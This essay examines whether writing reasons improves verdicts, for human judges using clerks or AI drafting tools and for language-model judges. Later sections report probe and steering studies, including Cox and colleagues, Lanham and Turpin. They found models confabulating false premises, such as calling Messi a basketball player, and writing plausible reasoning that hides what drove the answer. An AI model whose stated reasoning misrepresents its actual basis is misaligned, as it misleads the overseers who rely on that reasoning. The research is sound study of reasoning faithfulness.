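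Nobody knows how often clerks tell judges that a result can't be justified in a written opinion, or how judges respond. Wasby, in *Clerking for an Appellate Judge*, says that scholars know a good deal about how appeal judges vote but little about what happens between judges and clerks in chambers.

### Liu's experiment on delegation

The third study in Liu's 2018 article tests Chinese judges who delegate the reasons, as they might delegate an opinion to a law clerk. Liu calls this the opposite of reason writing, and he found that it "serves to reinforce biases."

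This result goes further than Posner's claim about a lost link. If delegating only removed the benefit of writing, judges who delegated should have been about as biased as judges who simply decided, but they were more biased. Perhaps judges who simply decide still feel that they might have to explain themselves, while judges who delegate feel that explaining is someone else's job. Judges who delegate may also trust a competent drafter to make any result look respectable.

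The result is a reason to worry about clerk-written opinions, but a single experiment isn't conclusive, especially as Liu's earlier evidence on writing and bias was only marginally significant. It also doesn't show whether an appeal judge or her colleagues would change their votes after reading the clerk's draft, as they still can. To test Lat's defence of editing, an experimenter would need to give some judges a draft supporting their biased verdict, let them revise both the draft and the verdict, and compare them with judges who had written their own drafts.

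Courts do object to some delegation of opinion writing. Oldfather cites a 2004 case in which the Third Circuit reprimanded a trial judge for adopting an opinion that one of the parties had prepared. Nobody neutral had worked on that draft, whereas a clerk at least works for the court.

### Rulings drafted by language models

Some judges now have a language model draft their reasons. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen, China, that is arguably the first in the world to do this systematically. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li call this pattern typical and expect it to last.

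In Shenzhen, the judge makes the initial decision, software drafts the reasons, and the judge revises the draft. In Liu and Li's 2019 experiments, judges who had reached a biased decision had to find legal techniques to justify it themselves. The Shenzhen software supplies a justification, and it cannot detect whether the judge reached the initial decision on proper grounds.

American judges describe more cautious use. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every judge in a National Center for State Courts survey said they used generative AI, and some used it to draft written work. But the survey targeted early adopters, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions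 for hearings. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it for first drafts of orders.

Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tested whether AI could find documents, summarise testimony and complete a rough draft of the opinion in a challenge to the state's 2021 election law (Rodriguez, 2026). The case had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts. Finding documents matters because Baker's explanation of "won't write" includes reading the record. A judge who searches 5,000 pages with AI may find a fact that rules out her tentative verdict, even if she never drafts a sentence, but she could miss that fact if the AI's summary leaves it out.

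### Guidance that tells judges to decide first

In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI, its first according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The guidance permits judges to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify AI output.

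*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), by an appeal judge in Louisiana, gives more detailed instructions. The model first compares the parties' papers, for example by listing the facts that one side emphasises and the other ignores. Staff check its answers against the record and keep notes on its errors. They ask it for an initial draft only "once a position is set", and then edit that draft. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns that turning to AI before reading the record and working through the hard questions can magnify a judge's confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and that critical thinking can "close off before it even begins."

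If the judge decides before the model drafts the opinion, the model can't choose the verdict. But the judge then settles on a verdict before anyone has tried writing the opinion, and gets a draft designed to support it. Engel's survey supports the opposite order, concluding from the experiments on judges that reasons reduce bias when judges give them before deciding. A judge could avoid both dangers by writing out her own reasons before deciding and then using the model to improve the prose.

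In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026), a retired judge, accepts AI as a tool but thinks judges must read the key pleadings and evidence and write the essential parts of their decisions themselves. Schlegel similarly told the ABA Journal in *How do judges use generative AI* that he was happy for AI to proofread and edit opinions but wanted "a human being struggling through" the decision. If Posner is right, much of that struggle happens while the judge is writing the draft.

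### Two orders with invented material

Two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025 and later explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit in New Jersey contained made-up quotations. An intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. One of his clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

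These cases show that a judge can issue an opinion without testing it at all. They are weaker evidence that AI drafting leads to wrong verdicts. Wingate's corrected order replaced the bad reasons but still blocked the law. Invented quotations are also fairly easy to catch, because anyone can look them up. A draft that cites real cases accurately but barely addresses the best argument for the losing side would be harder to notice.

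### Faster judgments

The main argument for AI drafting is speed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that in the three months after Shenzhen's courts introduced their system, judges resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than a year earlier. The average judge handling such cases resolved 49 a month, up from 33. That is a 48.5% increase per judge, so either about 12% fewer judges shared the work or the two figures use different baselines. Zheng (2026) reports a later figure from the court of 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and says dozens of other Chinese cities will adopt the system.

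These numbers all count finished cases. They don't measure whether the verdicts were right, or how often judges changed their initial decisions after reading the model's reasoning. The rate of changed decisions would be especially useful, and a court that records both the initial decision and the final judgment could easily calculate it. At 744 cases a year, a judge who works 250 days has to finish about three a day, which leaves little time to examine each draft closely.

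But delay also harms people. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* responds to a California appeal judge's objection to AI drafts by pointing to the litigants waiting for a decision. It argues that judges have revised and signed clerks' drafts for over a century, and that nobody calls this giving up judicial authority. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, thinks overworked courts will find quick, competent drafts almost irresistible.

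AI could also give reasons to people who now get none. A losing tenant, for example, might at least learn which precedent decided her case, even if generating that explanation did nothing to test the verdict. Milner rejects the usual excuses for writing less, including the argument that little is lost because clerks write most opinions anyway. She thinks decisions will get worse if courts adopt AI while keeping their present writing rules, but could improve if courts use the change to rethink what a good opinion is. She would prefer a short opinion that responds to the parties to a long one built from a template.

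### When every result writes

A model can draft an opinion for either side in minutes, which may make drafting less useful as a test of the verdict. In an invented example, judges cast 1,000 tentative votes, 100 of them wrong. When they write their own opinions, they get stuck on half of the wrong votes and 5% of the right ones. They therefore reconsider 95 votes, more than half of them wrong, and the error rate among the 905 they manage to write up is 5.5%. If a model writes a presentable opinion for all 1,000, nobody gets stuck and the error rate stays at 10%, unless the judges find the mistakes by reading.

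A clerk who gets stuck while drafting can tell the judge. A model asked to write for the tenant may produce smooth paragraphs about the text-message decision without any sign of trouble. It could add a warning that the precedent is a serious obstacle, but this is more likely if Marsh asks for one.

A fluent draft might also make Marsh more confident in her vote. Engel describes research suggesting that people reason from the evidence to a provisional conclusion and back again until everything seems to fit. They can become partisan in this way while believing that they are impartial. If everything in the draft already seems to fit, Marsh could be less likely to notice evidence that doesn't.

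No one has tested whether judges reconsider less often after reading such a draft. The nearest experiments that Engel cites concern computer predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. In the first, participants took little notice of the machine's advice, even when paid for accuracy, which suggests that people don't automatically defer to software. In a later one, Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested warnings about the machine's limits, like those the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires, and participants mostly ignored them. When the researchers made the warnings vivid and paid participants, the warnings backfired, and people followed the machine in cases where it was wrong and their own first judgment had been right. A risk score is very different from a draft opinion that agrees with the judge, but the result is discouraging for guidance that relies on telling judges to be careful.

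If many courts use the same software, they may make the same mistakes. A judge writing in the Daily Journal quotes the head of Learned Hand, which makes an AI tool for courts, who hopes people will get "the same justice in Richmond, Virginia as you do in Richmond, California." The judge worries more about losing independent thought than about inconsistency. Clerks in different chambers make different mistakes, and an appeals court that sees two conflicting opinions knows there is a question to resolve. If one model drafts both opinions, they may agree on a wrong reading of the law.

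Easier drafting could also help the judge. Writing a full opinion for each side used to take weeks, so judges rarely did it. Marsh can now ask for the best opinion for the landlord as well as the tenant and compare how each treats the text-message decision. As in Liu's bribery experiment, she would see both sides' arguments before deciding, but she would read them instead of writing them. She would then check both drafts against the record and the cases, and decide for the side whose draft was better supported.

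## Language-model judges that reason before or after the verdict

In Shenzhen's courts, a judge chooses the result and a model then writes the reasons. A language-model judge does both, so a researcher can have it write the reasons before the verdict, after it or not at all, and count how many verdicts change. Li and colleagues represent a model judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes one or more answers and returns a result. Comparing these setups requires adding the reasons and the randomness in token sampling to the formula.

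### How the order affects the probabilities

Let *x* be the whole prompt, *v* the verdict and *r* the stated reasons. A verdict-first judge draws its verdict from the first of these probabilities and then its reasons from the second:

P(*v* | *x*), then P(*r* | *x*, *v*)

The vertical bar means "given". The first probability doesn't contain *r*, so the reasons can't alter the verdict, however good or bad they are. A reason-first judge writes *r* before *v*, and its chance of reaching verdict *v* is

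Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) P(*v* | *x*, *r*)

The sum covers every text the model might write, multiplying the chance of writing that text by the chance of verdict *v* given that text. Suppose a judge is comparing answers A and B, and A contains a wrong date. In 70% of runs, the judge mentions the date in its reasons, and it picks B in 90% of those runs. In the other 30%, it writes about style, and it picks B in 20% of those. Overall, it picks B with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the same model had to give its verdict at once, it might pick B 50% of the time, or 95%. Writing reasons can therefore make the right verdict more or less likely, depending on what the model tends to write.

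The prompt also differs between arrangements because it has to specify the order. A request for reasons after the verdict is part of *x*, so it can change the verdict, although the reasons written after the verdict can't.

A reasoning model writes a working text, *t*, before anything the user sees. It draws *t* from P(*t* | *x*), then the verdict from P(*v* | *x*, *t*) and the visible reasons from P(*r* | *x*, *t*, *v*). The visible reasons still come too late to affect the verdict, but the working text can affect it, and may contain a full comparison of the answers, a provisional choice and a change of mind. Such a model is verdict-first only if the researcher switches the working text off.

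### Ten verdicts corrected and six spoiled

In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and gets 70 right when it gives only a verdict. When it writes reasons first, it corrects 10 of the 30 wrong verdicts but gets 6 of the 70 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises 4 points, to 74%, while 16 verdicts change. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss most of these changes.

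But some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict the second time. If a judge gives its usual verdict on each pair 90% of the time, two runs will disagree on about 18 pairs in 100 (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18), which is more than the 16 changes that seemed to come from writing reasons. The researcher should therefore run the verdict-only prompt twice and count how many verdicts change. If only 5 change, writing reasons probably accounts for many of the 16, but if 18 change, the 16 are no evidence that writing reasons had any effect.

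The gain in accuracy could be luck too. If writing neither helped nor hurt, each changed verdict would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time. With 1,000 pairs and a split of 100 to 60, that chance would be about 0.2%.

Real judges can be this unstable even when the software always picks the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, through two hosting services. The verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases (22%), and they shifted in a consistent direction. In 28 cases, the second service returned "conflicting evidence" where the first had returned a verdict for one side, while the reverse happened in only 5. A researcher who had changed both the service and the order of reasons and verdict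 could easily have attributed the shift to the order.

### The first tests, in 2023

The usual reason-first prompt goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced much of the field to model judges. The paper's GPT-4 judge agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. It did much worse on answers to maths problems, failing in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, which already asked for an explanation before the verdict. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before looking for mistakes, it failed in 6. Both prompts had the judge write before giving a verdict, so the improvement came from what it wrote. Solving the problem independently gives the judge some chance of catching a mistake that it could otherwise repeat when explaining why one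 answer seems better.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, first tested judges that gave scores before explaining them. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing which answer came first. They argued that an explanation written after a score can't support it, so they asked for the evidence first. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. Averaging several evaluations with the answers in both orders raised agreement further, to 62.5% and 58.7%. For GPT-4, this repetition and swapping helped more than writing the evidence first, which improved agreement by only about three questions out of 80.

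Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies in three ways: a rating alone, a rating followed by an explanation, or an analysis followed by a rating. Both versions with written reasons matched human ratings better than the rating alone. Wang's argument predicts this improvement when the analysis comes first, but not when the explanation comes after the rating. An explanation written after the rating couldn't have improved it, but the request for one could have, since it was in the prompt from the start. Comparing reason-first judges with judges that give no reasons therefore mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the reasons themselves.

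### Thirteen judges without their explanations

In December 2025, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a much larger test, a benchmark called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts. The standard prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. A second prompt gives the same criteria but forbids any explanation.

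SAGE measures a judge's consistency by the share of pairs on which its preference changes when the two answers swap places. The six answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, while the six answers in the hard set all come from one model and so are much closer in quality.

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without explanations. The worst affected was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which contradicted itself on 22% of pairs with explanations and 36% without. On the hard set, seven judges became less consistent and six became more so, though three of those six barely changed. Eight of the thirteen are shown here:

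| Judge | Hard pairs judged inconsistently, with explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |

The SAGE paper concludes that weaker judges need explanations on hard comparisons, while some of the strongest do as well or better without them. The results only loosely support this. GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges, yet it improved considerably when it stopped explaining. Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than Qwen3-30B, hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so the second prompt removed their explanations but not the reasoning they write before answering. Their small changes are therefore weak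 evidence that strong judges can do without reasoning.

Among the 13 judges, the more consistent ones made fewer errors on questions with known answers (correlation 0.89). But that compares different models, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped explaining. Human raters were inconsistent on 33% of hard pairs, although a different person judged each order.

In another test, the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and then applied them to all 15 pairs, and inconsistency fell by 16%. Fixed criteria make it harder for the judge to change standards to suit each pair. When it writes a separate explanation for each pair, it may reward detail in one comparison and brevity in the next.

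Adding text from other judges mostly did harm. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated each hard pair in different roles, inconsistency rose from 39% to 65%. In one transcript, the first speaker wrongly stated that no evidence links the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two accepted this, and all three chose the worse answer. For Qwen3-30B, debate was worse than an ordinary explanation. Its inconsistency on the hard set was 52% with debate, compared with 41% when a single copy explained its verdict and 65% without explanations.

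### Judges trained to reason

Developers have also trained judges to reason at length before deciding. JudgeLRM is a family of such judges, trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On SAGE's hard set, the 7-billion-parameter judge was inconsistent on 64% of pairs, compared with 82% for its starting model. The 3-billion-parameter judge was inconsistent more often than its starting model, on 76% of pairs compared with 69%.

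M-Prometheus, another family based on Qwen2.5, did considerably better at both sizes (49% and 53%). Its developers trained it on 480,000 example evaluations. The two families differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison can't show whether training a judge to reason helped or hurt. The SAGE researchers suspect that JudgeLRM picked up biases from its data. If so, longer reasoning may have led it to produce more justifications for biased verdicts.

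Changing the amount of reasoning within one model is a cleaner test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and its verdicts became only slightly more consistent as the setting increased.

### Why the verdict looks certain once the reasons are written

Xu wanted to know how close a model judge had come to choosing a different verdict. The judges checked claims against supplied evidence and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The correct verdict was "conflicting evidence", but a panel of three models returned "refuted".

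One way to check whether a judge's decision was close is to look at the probabilities of the possible verdict words when it writes its verdict. If "refuted" had 55% and "conflicting" had 40%, the decision was close. Xu checked these probabilities for gpt-oss-120b, whose answer had to contain a reasoning field followed by a verdict field. Across 279 answers, the word it chose always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words.

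The judge's apparent certainty about all 279 claims isn't informative, because each verdict only repeated an answer that the reasoning had already stated or implied. In the reason-first formula, P(*v* | *x*, *r*) is almost 1 for a single verdict, and nearly all the uncertainty is in P(*r* | *x*), the probability of writing those reasons. To measure how close a decision was, a researcher has to run the judge many times on the same claim and count how often the reasons lead to a different verdict.

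This doesn't prove that the reasons produced the verdict. The model's internal state might already have favored "refuted" before it wrote the first word, in which case both the reasons and the verdict followed from that state. Probes of a model's internal activity can help distinguish these possibilities.

The same certainty can make scores less informative. Suppose a judge that gives no reasons rates two answers from 1 to 5. For the first answer, it puts 30% probability on a score of 3, 50% on 4 and 20% on 5. For the second, it puts 10%, 50% and 40% on the same scores. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 3.9 and 4.3, so the second answer looks better. If the judge writes reasons first and then puts almost 100% on 4 both times, that difference disappears. Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment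 Distribution* that using the average consistently beat using the most likely score, and that written reasoning can collapse the spread of scores, which often made the judge worse.

Ignoring the spread can make a judge less consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a judge's scores from 1 to 5 agreed with its choices in direct comparisons of the same answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, the scores and choices conflicted for 23% of pairs. Using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, reduced this to 15%. A reason-first judge could recover some of the lost spread by writing several sets of reasons and averaging the resulting scores, but each set takes time and money to generate.

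### Listing the evidence on both sides

In Xu's ordinary set-up, each judge wrote some reasoning before its verdict. Xu also tested a version in which the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without choosing a verdict. The judge then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict under the usual instructions. Liu's judges did much the same in the bribery case.

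About 150 of the claims had conflicting evidence, so a one-sided verdict on them counted as a mistake. Xu reports how many mistakes each judge made with and without the list, and how many of the original ones the list removed. The number of new mistakes follows by subtraction:

| Judge | Mistakes without list | Removed by list | New mistakes | Mistakes with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 | 7 | 27 |
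| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 | 16 | 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 | 19 | 37 |

gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer mistakes, and 46 of its verdicts changed. Many of those changes could be noise, since the same model changed 22% of its verdicts when Xu switched only the hosting service. Two runs on the same service would probably agree more often than that, but Xu did not repeat the runs.

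The list also led some models to make more mistakes on claims where the evidence pointed only one way. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called the evidence conflicting for 9 of 100 such claims without the list and for 20 with it, though it made 17 fewer mistakes of the other kind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly called the evidence conflicting for only about three more claims with the list, and gpt-oss-120b for no more than before. Making a judge write something under both headings may encourage it to treat weak evidence as if it mattered.

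Writing down the opposing evidence often failed to change the verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. That may sometimes be reasonable, because a judge can acknowledge a point and give it little weight. Xu counts these verdicts as wrong because they differ from the benchmark's labels, but those labels are open to question, since two people who relabelled 20 of the claims agreed on only 10.

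The instructions affected the verdicts more than the list did. Xu's usual prompt included a definition of "conflicting", examples, and an instruction not to turn a mixed case into a one-sided one. Removing these raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence from 29% to 63%.

Answering a specific question first can help as well. *Diverging Decisions* found that mock jurors decided differently when they had to answer four questions about a defamation claim, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports a related effect in model judges. The judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. A good explanation tells people what to change to get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna gave an explanation that would work a higher overall quality rating than one that wouldn't about 94% of the time when it had just answered whether acting on the explanation would succeed,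 and 89% of the time when it was asked only about quality. Either the question or the judge's answer to it might have caused the improvement, since both were in the text when the judge rated quality.

### Changing a verdict that is already written

Appeal judges usually work by draft-and-revise, which adds a third step to the verdict-first formula. The judge draws a provisional verdict *v*₁ from P(*v* | *x*), writes reasons from P(*r* | *x*, *v*₁), and draws a final verdict from P(*v* | *x*, *v*₁, *r*). The final verdict can depend on both the reasons and the provisional verdict, which is still in the text. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier text might keep a bad verdict only because it has already written it.

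Language-model judges sometimes revise a verdict without being asked. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that compared two answers and often began with the letter of one of them. In 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge and task, the judge opened with one letter and chose the other after reasoning. Among these tests, this is the closest match to Rubin's judge, who begins an opinion for one side and ends up writing for the other. The abstract does not report whether the second letter was more often right.

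Villuri and colleagues mainly studied a shortcut that saves evaluators money. The evaluator takes as the verdict whichever letter is more likely to be the model's first token, without letting the model write anything. Three judges from the Qwen3 family would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the shortcut mostly picked whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the answers, the chosen letter failed to follow the better answer on 90% of those pairs, compared with 48% when the judge wrote a full response. Even so, overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. A judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time, so on close pairs a large gain in consistency can bring almost no gain in accuracy.

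Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) tested draft-and-revise directly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, though with models solving problems instead of judging answers. The model gave an answer, reviewed it for mistakes and answered again. The reviews introduced more errors than they fixed, so GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two.

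The instructions partly explain this result, because they told the model to find problems with its answer, and a model that follows them will find problems in right answers too. An appeal judge drafting an opinion has the opposite task of defending the provisional verdict. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer reasoning models often check and correct themselves in their working text.

To imitate an appeal court more closely, researchers could ask a model judge for a verdict, have it write the best opinion it can for that side, and then ask for a final verdict. In a second group of runs, they would skip the opinion and ask for the verdict again. Comparing the groups would show how many changes came from writing the opinion rather than from being asked twice. Researchers could also have the model write the opinion for the side it had rejected. If the verdict tended to move towards whichever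 side the model had just defended, that would suggest the model was persuading itself.

### Models that decide legal cases

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so they first had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. They then ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times.

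GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured the defence. The general's likeability made no reliable difference. In both respects, GPT-4o behaved more like the law students than the federal judges. It also mentioned precedent in 99% of its rationales, compared with 61% for the judges.

Posner and Saran found no run in which GPT-4o's decision contradicted its reasons, while three of the 31 judges (about 10%) made decisions that contradicted theirs. Those judges probably entered the wrong vote by mistake. A model writes its decision and reasons in one continuous text, so whichever comes second depends on the first, and the two will nearly always match. They would be just as likely to match if the reasons were a rationalisation of the decision.

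Another of their tests bears more directly on whether the reasons mattered. They gave GPT-4o the version with the likeable general and a precedent supporting conviction, and told it to apply one of five legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction under all five, though its stated reasons changed with the instructions. Under legal realism, which allows for moral and practical considerations, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold people accountable. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was justifying the same verdict in different ways than that it reached the verdict through each philosophy, although a realist could sincerely favour conviction.

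In another test, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar evaluating the trial court's decision instead of a judge deciding the appeal. The general's character now affected the verdict, though the article is unclear about which way. Like the human judges' rationales, GPT-4o's didn't mention his character.

Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout was influenced by the general's character, while Gemini 3 Pro was not. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries they gave GPT-4o had left out the details about him. But they also report that those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. GPT-4.1 followed the precedent at one randomness setting and went against it at another, so some of the differences between models may also be unstable. Several of the newer models reason before they answer, but they differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so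 these results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Posner and Saran asked for a rationale throughout, so they couldn't see whether giving reasons changes the verdict. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result, and compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, requiring reasons had little effect on the models. In experiments on people that Katz and Zamir published in 2025, having to justify a decision in writing moved participants towards the rule.

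The models' verdicts may have been too consistent for written reasons to change them much. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. A person torn between the rule and the fair result may decide while writing, but a model that applies the rule nearly every time without giving reasons can't apply it much more often with them. The models' verdicts also varied far less than people's, so few of the cases were close for the models, even if they were hard for the judges. The effect of writing would be easier to detect in cases where a model's verdict changes from one run to the next.

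## Whether a model's verdict is settled before it writes its reasons

In Katz and Zamir's experiments, language models applied or ignored a legal rule so consistently that writing reasons had little room to change the verdict. Such consistent verdicts may be settled before the model starts writing. The response can't show whether they were, so researchers look for the verdict in the model's internal activity before it writes its reasons, or alter the reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

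A model converts each token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through a series of layers. A probe is a simple statistical tool used to predict one thing from those numbers, here the answer the model is about to give.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the models' activations at the final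 colon.

They used 500 questions of each kind to build the probe. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

*w* is a direction in the space of activations. For 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations aligned with *w*, and close alignment predicted "yes". They also shuffled which answer was labelled A and which B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a bias toward one letter.

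Cox and colleagues report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is usually higher than the share of correct predictions. If the model says "yes" half the time and the probe's readings for "yes" and "no" questions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 means that about 84% of predictions are right, and 0.69 means about 64%.

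The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms and social acceptability, good on sport and fairly weak on logic. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet its probe had an AUC of 0.99, so the probe must have predicted most of the model's mistakes rather than simply detecting the correct answer.

### Steering the model towards the other answer

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies the answer without causing it. To test for a cause, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model wrote. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations *x* in one layer with

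*x* + *αw*

where a positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes", a negative one pushes it towards "no", and a larger number pushes harder. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed just as hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

For every model and task, pushing along *w* changed answers more often than pushing in a random direction. Strong random pushes also changed many answers, levelling off at around half, as expected if they had damaged the model so badly that it was guessing. Random pushes changed fewer answers in the two larger models, so the contrast was clearest there.

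The written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a premise to support its answer. In other cases, the premises were true but didn't support the conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were.

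Most often, however, the model both invented premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning, and they published a sample of 200 responses that it classified twice. In the first round, it labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as having only invented premises, 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow, and five as sound. Those five labels are presumably mistakes, since all 200 answers were wrong. Harder pushes produced more responses with both faults, so many of these may have come from the push damaging the model rather than from the model defending a verdict.

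The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer. They acknowledge that this may have directly biased the choice of the last few words, which could explain the limes but not why a model would call Messi a basketball player several words earlier. To separate the two effects, they would have to stop pushing before the model states its answer.

### Removing the reasons or replacing them

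In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied with the task and the size of the model, and larger models sometimes gave the same answer despite the changes. The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could write plausible reasoning that left out the feature of the prompt that had influenced their answer. Those models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the methods.

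Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task. They replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, along with the probe scores and the average effect of reasoning on accuracy.

| Task | Probe AUC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed when reasoning replaced |
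|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

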